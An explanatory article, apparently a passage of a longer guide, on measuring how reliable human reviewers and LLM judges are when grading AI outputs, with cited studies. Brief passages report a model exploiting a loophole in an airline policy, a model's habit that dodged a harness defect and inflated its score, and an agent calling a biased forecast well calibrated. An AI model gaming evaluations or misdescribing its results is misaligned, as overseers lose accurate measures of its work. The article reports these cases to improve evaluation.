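If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both reviewers would say "fine" 76.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.90) and "faulty" 1.5% of the time (0.15 × 0.10), so they would agree 78% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. By a common convention, agreement is "substantial" only above 0.6.

Kappa depends on how common the fault is, so it helps to publish the whole table. If about half the outputs were faulty, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. A low kappa may mean the definition is unclear, or that experts really disagree, as the three psychiatrists did. A high kappa doesn't prove the reviewers are right, because people can share a mistake.

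Evaluators can also calculate kappa between a model judge and a person. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between two chatbot answers in 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons. If the model and the people each chose the first answer about half the time, kappa was only about 0.37.

### Building the test and reading the results

Once the definitions are stable, evaluators can build cases with known answers for each kind of failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, which is enough to notice large changes. Each task should come with a solution that passes, to prove that the task is possible. The set should also include cases where the tested behaviour would be wrong, because a test that only rewards searching the web will favour an agent that always searches.

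After scoring, someone should read the failures. If a strong model fails a task on all of many attempts, Anthropic says the problem is more likely to be the task than the model's ability. Sometimes the answer key is too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the expected answer.

Some of the passes need reading too. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a new model that seemed much better than an earlier one. An Anthropic engineer read the transcripts and found that the model habitually limited how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the improvement disappeared once the engineer fixed the defect. If a reader checks 30 random passes and finds nothing wrong, the share of false passes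 is probably below 10%, assuming the reader would notice a false pass.

### Measuring the reviewer

To measure a reviewer's errors, an evaluator can mix outputs of known quality into the reviewer's normal work without saying which they are. The reviewer's sensitivity is the share of correct outputs accepted, and specificity is the share of wrong outputs rejected. If *a* is the approval rate on the ordinary outputs, the true share of correct outputs is

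*p* = (*a* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the earlier formula for the share of outputs accepted, solved for the share that are correct. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. For the invented reviewer, who approves 74% of outputs with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.40, the formula gives (0.74 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40, so 40% of the outputs are correct.

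The result is less certain than it looks, because the evaluator has to estimate all three inputs from samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the standard error is

√[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*m*₀ + *p*² *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m*₁] / (*s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1)

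Here *s*₀ is the specificity, measured on *m*₀ outputs known to be wrong; *s*₁ is the sensitivity, measured on *m*₁ outputs known to be right; and *n* is the number of ordinary outputs. The table applies this to three invented reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.95. Each has judged 1,000 ordinary outputs, 40% of them correct, plus 100 known to be right and 100 known to be wrong.

| Specificity | Denominator | Approval rate | 95% interval for *p* | Estimate if approval were 2 points higher |
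|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 44% | 34% to 46% | 42% |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 74% | 21% to 59% | 46% |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 92% | 0% to 100% | 80% |

The reviewer with a specificity of 0.10 barely distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones, so a tiny change in its approval rate doubles the estimate. If the denominator is zero, the formula is undefined. Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that the correction also fails for the food-ordering agent's check, which approved every conversation.

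For the reviewer with a specificity of 0.40, about three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so the evaluator should add mostly outputs known to be wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten outputs known to be right and about ten known to be wrong, then using the results to decide how to split the rest.

They also give an example in which about 200 labelled outputs bring the interval's width below 0.1, given a specificity of 0.7, a sensitivity of 0.9 and an unlimited number of outputs judged by the model. But the approval rate in that example is 30%, which corrects to an accuracy of zero, so the interval can extend only upward. With an approval rate of 50%, the formula above implies that nearly 900 labelled outputs would be needed for the same width.

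Even a good assessor's count needs correcting when what it counts is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from *Nature* journals, GPT-5.4 classified pairs of points from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. If a classifier with these error rates called 5% of a large set similar, the corrected figure would be only about 2%.

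The researchers had to assume that these error rates held across all 65,704 pairs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such an assumption can fail badly in a comparison of two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a denominator of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

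The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to help choose a model but does not hide the uncertainty. Fiedler advises evaluators to measure the judge separately on each model and to weaken their claims when the denominator is small.

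### Choosing the known-bad cases

A reviewer's measured specificity depends on which errors the evaluator plants. A reviewer who catches every obvious error may miss subtle ones, so the planted errors should resemble those found in the first reading.

In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) proposes making the cases in pairs. The evaluator copies a case that has a verified answer and changes one fact, so that a difference in the verdict is easier to trace to that fact. Lavinda calls this a calibration protocol, in the sense of checking a laboratory instrument against a known sample.

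Lavinda had ChatGPT assess one sound report of a student chemistry experiment and five altered versions. In each conversation, Lavinda first made a neutral request to calculate the yield and evaluate the work, then wrote that a teaching assistant had said something was wrong, without saying what, and finally asked for a line-by-line check. ChatGPT noticed three of the five faults after the first request and all five after the hint.

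One altered report listed 2.75 litres of an ingredient instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT did not flag the error and calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%. After a hint, it identified the wrong unit but still gave the yield as 51.2%, when the correct figure was about 55.5%. Evaluators should therefore score finding an error and correcting it separately.

The sound report was also useful. ChatGPT calculated the report's yield correctly, but by the end of the conversation it was calling the melting point "almost too good". Prompting an assessor to look harder can make it more suspicious of everything, which would look like an improvement in a test containing only faulty cases.

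This was a small demonstration with one run per case. Lavinda graded the responses alone, knowing which reports were faulty, and could not identify the version of ChatGPT. Some of the altered reports contained more than one change. Finding three faults out of five is compatible with a true detection rate from about 15% to 95%.

### Using a few good labels to correct many cheap ones

An evaluator who can get trusted labels for a random sample of the real outputs doesn't need to plant anything. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine such a sample with a much larger number of cheap labels:

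estimate = judge's average on all outputs − (judge's average − experts' average on the sample)

Suppose a model judge grades 10,000 outputs and accepts 74% of them. Experts check a random 100 of the 10,000 and find 42 correct. The judge accepted 76 of the same 100, so it overestimated accuracy by 34 percentage points. Subtracting this from 74% gives a corrected estimate of 40% for the full set.

This removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. A lenient judge's mistakes vary so much from one output to the next that the corrected estimate can be less certain than an estimate from the experts' labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) gives the judge less weight when its labels are poor predictors of the experts' labels. The table compares the lenient judge with a stricter one that accepts 46 of the 100 outputs, including 40 of the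 42 correct ones.

| Method | 95% margin of error | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 expert labels alone | ±9.7 points | 100 |
| With lenient judge, original method | ±10.1 points | 91 |
| With lenient judge, PPI++ | ±8.9 points | 117 |
| With stricter judge, original method | ±5.6 points | 301 |
| With stricter judge, PPI++ | ±5.3 points | 333 |

For PPI++, the equivalent number of labels is approximately

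*n* / [1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

where *n* is the number of expert labels, *N* is the total number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations and concluded that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth the trouble below 0.2. GPT-5.2's 68% agreement with people's preferences implies a ρ² of about 0.13, if each side again chose the first answer half the time.

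Many researchers skip the correction if the judge agrees well with people on a small sample. Arawjo shows why this is risky, using 860 essays on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores showed no significant difference between the topics (*p* = 0.47). The average scores of six model judges did show a significant difference (*p* = 0.0002), largely because the models overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

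A researcher who compared the models' scores with the raters' on 30 random essays per topic would have found a kappa of 0.66 (in the version for graded scores) and might well have published the false result. After the models' scores were corrected using the raters' scores for those essays, the difference was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.31). Kappa did not reveal the problem because it measures overall agreement, which can be high even when a small error favours one group.

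For the correction, Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels per group, from people who don't know which group an output belongs to. Evaluators must choose the outputs at random and must not adjust the judge's instructions on those same outputs, since that would make the judge look better than it is. If they use earlier results to choose what to label next, they need a specialised version of the method, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

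### A model judge as a second reader

A model judge can flag cases for a person to recheck, which helps find the individual wrong verdicts that correcting an average doesn't reveal. *Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks* (Zhang, Arvin and colleagues, 2026) tested three automatic evaluators at Amazon on two AI agents that answer questions about demand forecasts and delivery times. For each agent, one expert labelled 36 recorded runs, and colleagues cross-checked the ambiguous ones. In the final labels, 33 of the 72 runs contained a failure.

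| Evaluator | What it could see | Failed runs rejected | Sound runs accepted | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Evals (model judge) | Full record of the run | 30 of 33 | 35 of 39 | 0.81 |
| PromptFoo (model judge) | Answer and some added text | 29 of 33 | 20 of 39 | 0.39 |
| Agenta (text matching) | Text only | 33 of 33 | 0 of 39 | 0 |

Agenta caught every failure because it rejected every run. The model judges differed mainly in the information they were given. Strands Evals, which had the record of the run, caught eight of nine cases in which an agent used the wrong tools, while PromptFoo, which did not have it, caught one.

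The experts had passed nine of the failures and changed their labels after an automatic evaluator flagged them. In five cases, an agent had put the wrong filter in a database query. The query was valid and returned correct results, so the expert saw nothing wrong, but the evaluator checked queries against written rules for which filters to use. In the other four, an agent described a forecast as well calibrated when it was consistently too low, and the expert, who didn't know the metric well, accepted this.

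The paper gives the experts' miss rate as 9 in 72, or 12.5%, but 72 is the total number of runs, including those without failures. The experts missed 9 of the 49 separate failures found in those runs, or 18%. The true rate could be higher, because the paper describes no recheck of runs that both the experts and the evaluators had passed.

Changing labels to match an evaluator's verdicts also raises that evaluator's score. When the researchers left out the nine cases to check for this, the share of failures detected fell only from 91% to 88%. The judges' inconsistency is a bigger practical problem. When Strands Evals judged the same cases five times, it gave the same verdict every time on only 82% of them. The researchers therefore advise against letting these judges block or approve a release automatically.

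Even a carefully labelled set of cases needs regular additions. New questions, generated with a tool after the 72 runs, exposed a bug that those runs had missed. One agent extracted the last letter of a product code in a way that the database didn't support, so its queries returned nothing and it told users there was no data.

### When there is no answer key

These corrections all need some trusted labels. Arawjo notes that prediction-powered inference can't resolve disagreement between raters about what a good output is.

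Part of the output can often still be checked. For a research report, Anthropic suggests testing separately whether the sources support each claim and whether the report includes the facts that any good answer needs. This leaves less to opinion. If the outcome will be known later, reviewers can record their forecasts and confidence now and score them then. If a result comes from an experiment, repeating the experiment is better than asking more people whether the write-up is convincing.

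When expert opinion is the only evidence available, reviewers should work independently and without knowing who or what produced each output. Comparing their findings then gives a rough estimate of how many faults they missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so if they worked independently, the second probably found about half of all the faults. That would make about 30 in total. Together they found 25, so about five remain.

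This estimate is usually too low, because reviewers tend to find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones. The 12 teachers who all accepted an error about cell division would have estimated that no errors remained.

Evaluators should publish each reviewer's approval rate as well as the average, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the reviewer.

### What each method costs

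Mechanical checks cost almost nothing to run once written. Model judges are more flexible and still cheap. In Amazon's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost five times as much per verdict as Claude Haiku, and Claude Opus 4 cost 25 times as much. In a trial of ten cases, Opus found no failures that Sonnet had missed.

Expert time is usually the largest expense. The clinicians who checked GPT-4 Turbo's medical answers took a median of 29 minutes per question, and at that speed 100 labels take about 48 hours. Adding the stricter judge from the invented example would make those 100 labels as informative as 333 without a judge, saving over 110 hours of expert time. The lenient judge would save about eight hours, and setting it up might take more work than that.

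Planting known cases can also require a lot of reviewing. In the example with a specificity of 0.40, the reviewer judged 1,200 outputs and the evaluator still knew the system's accuracy only to within about 19 points. Trusted labels for 100 random outputs would have given a margin of about 10 points. Planting cases therefore makes most sense when the review will happen anyway, as when doctors check an AI scribe's notes, and the evaluator wants to know how reliable their approval is.
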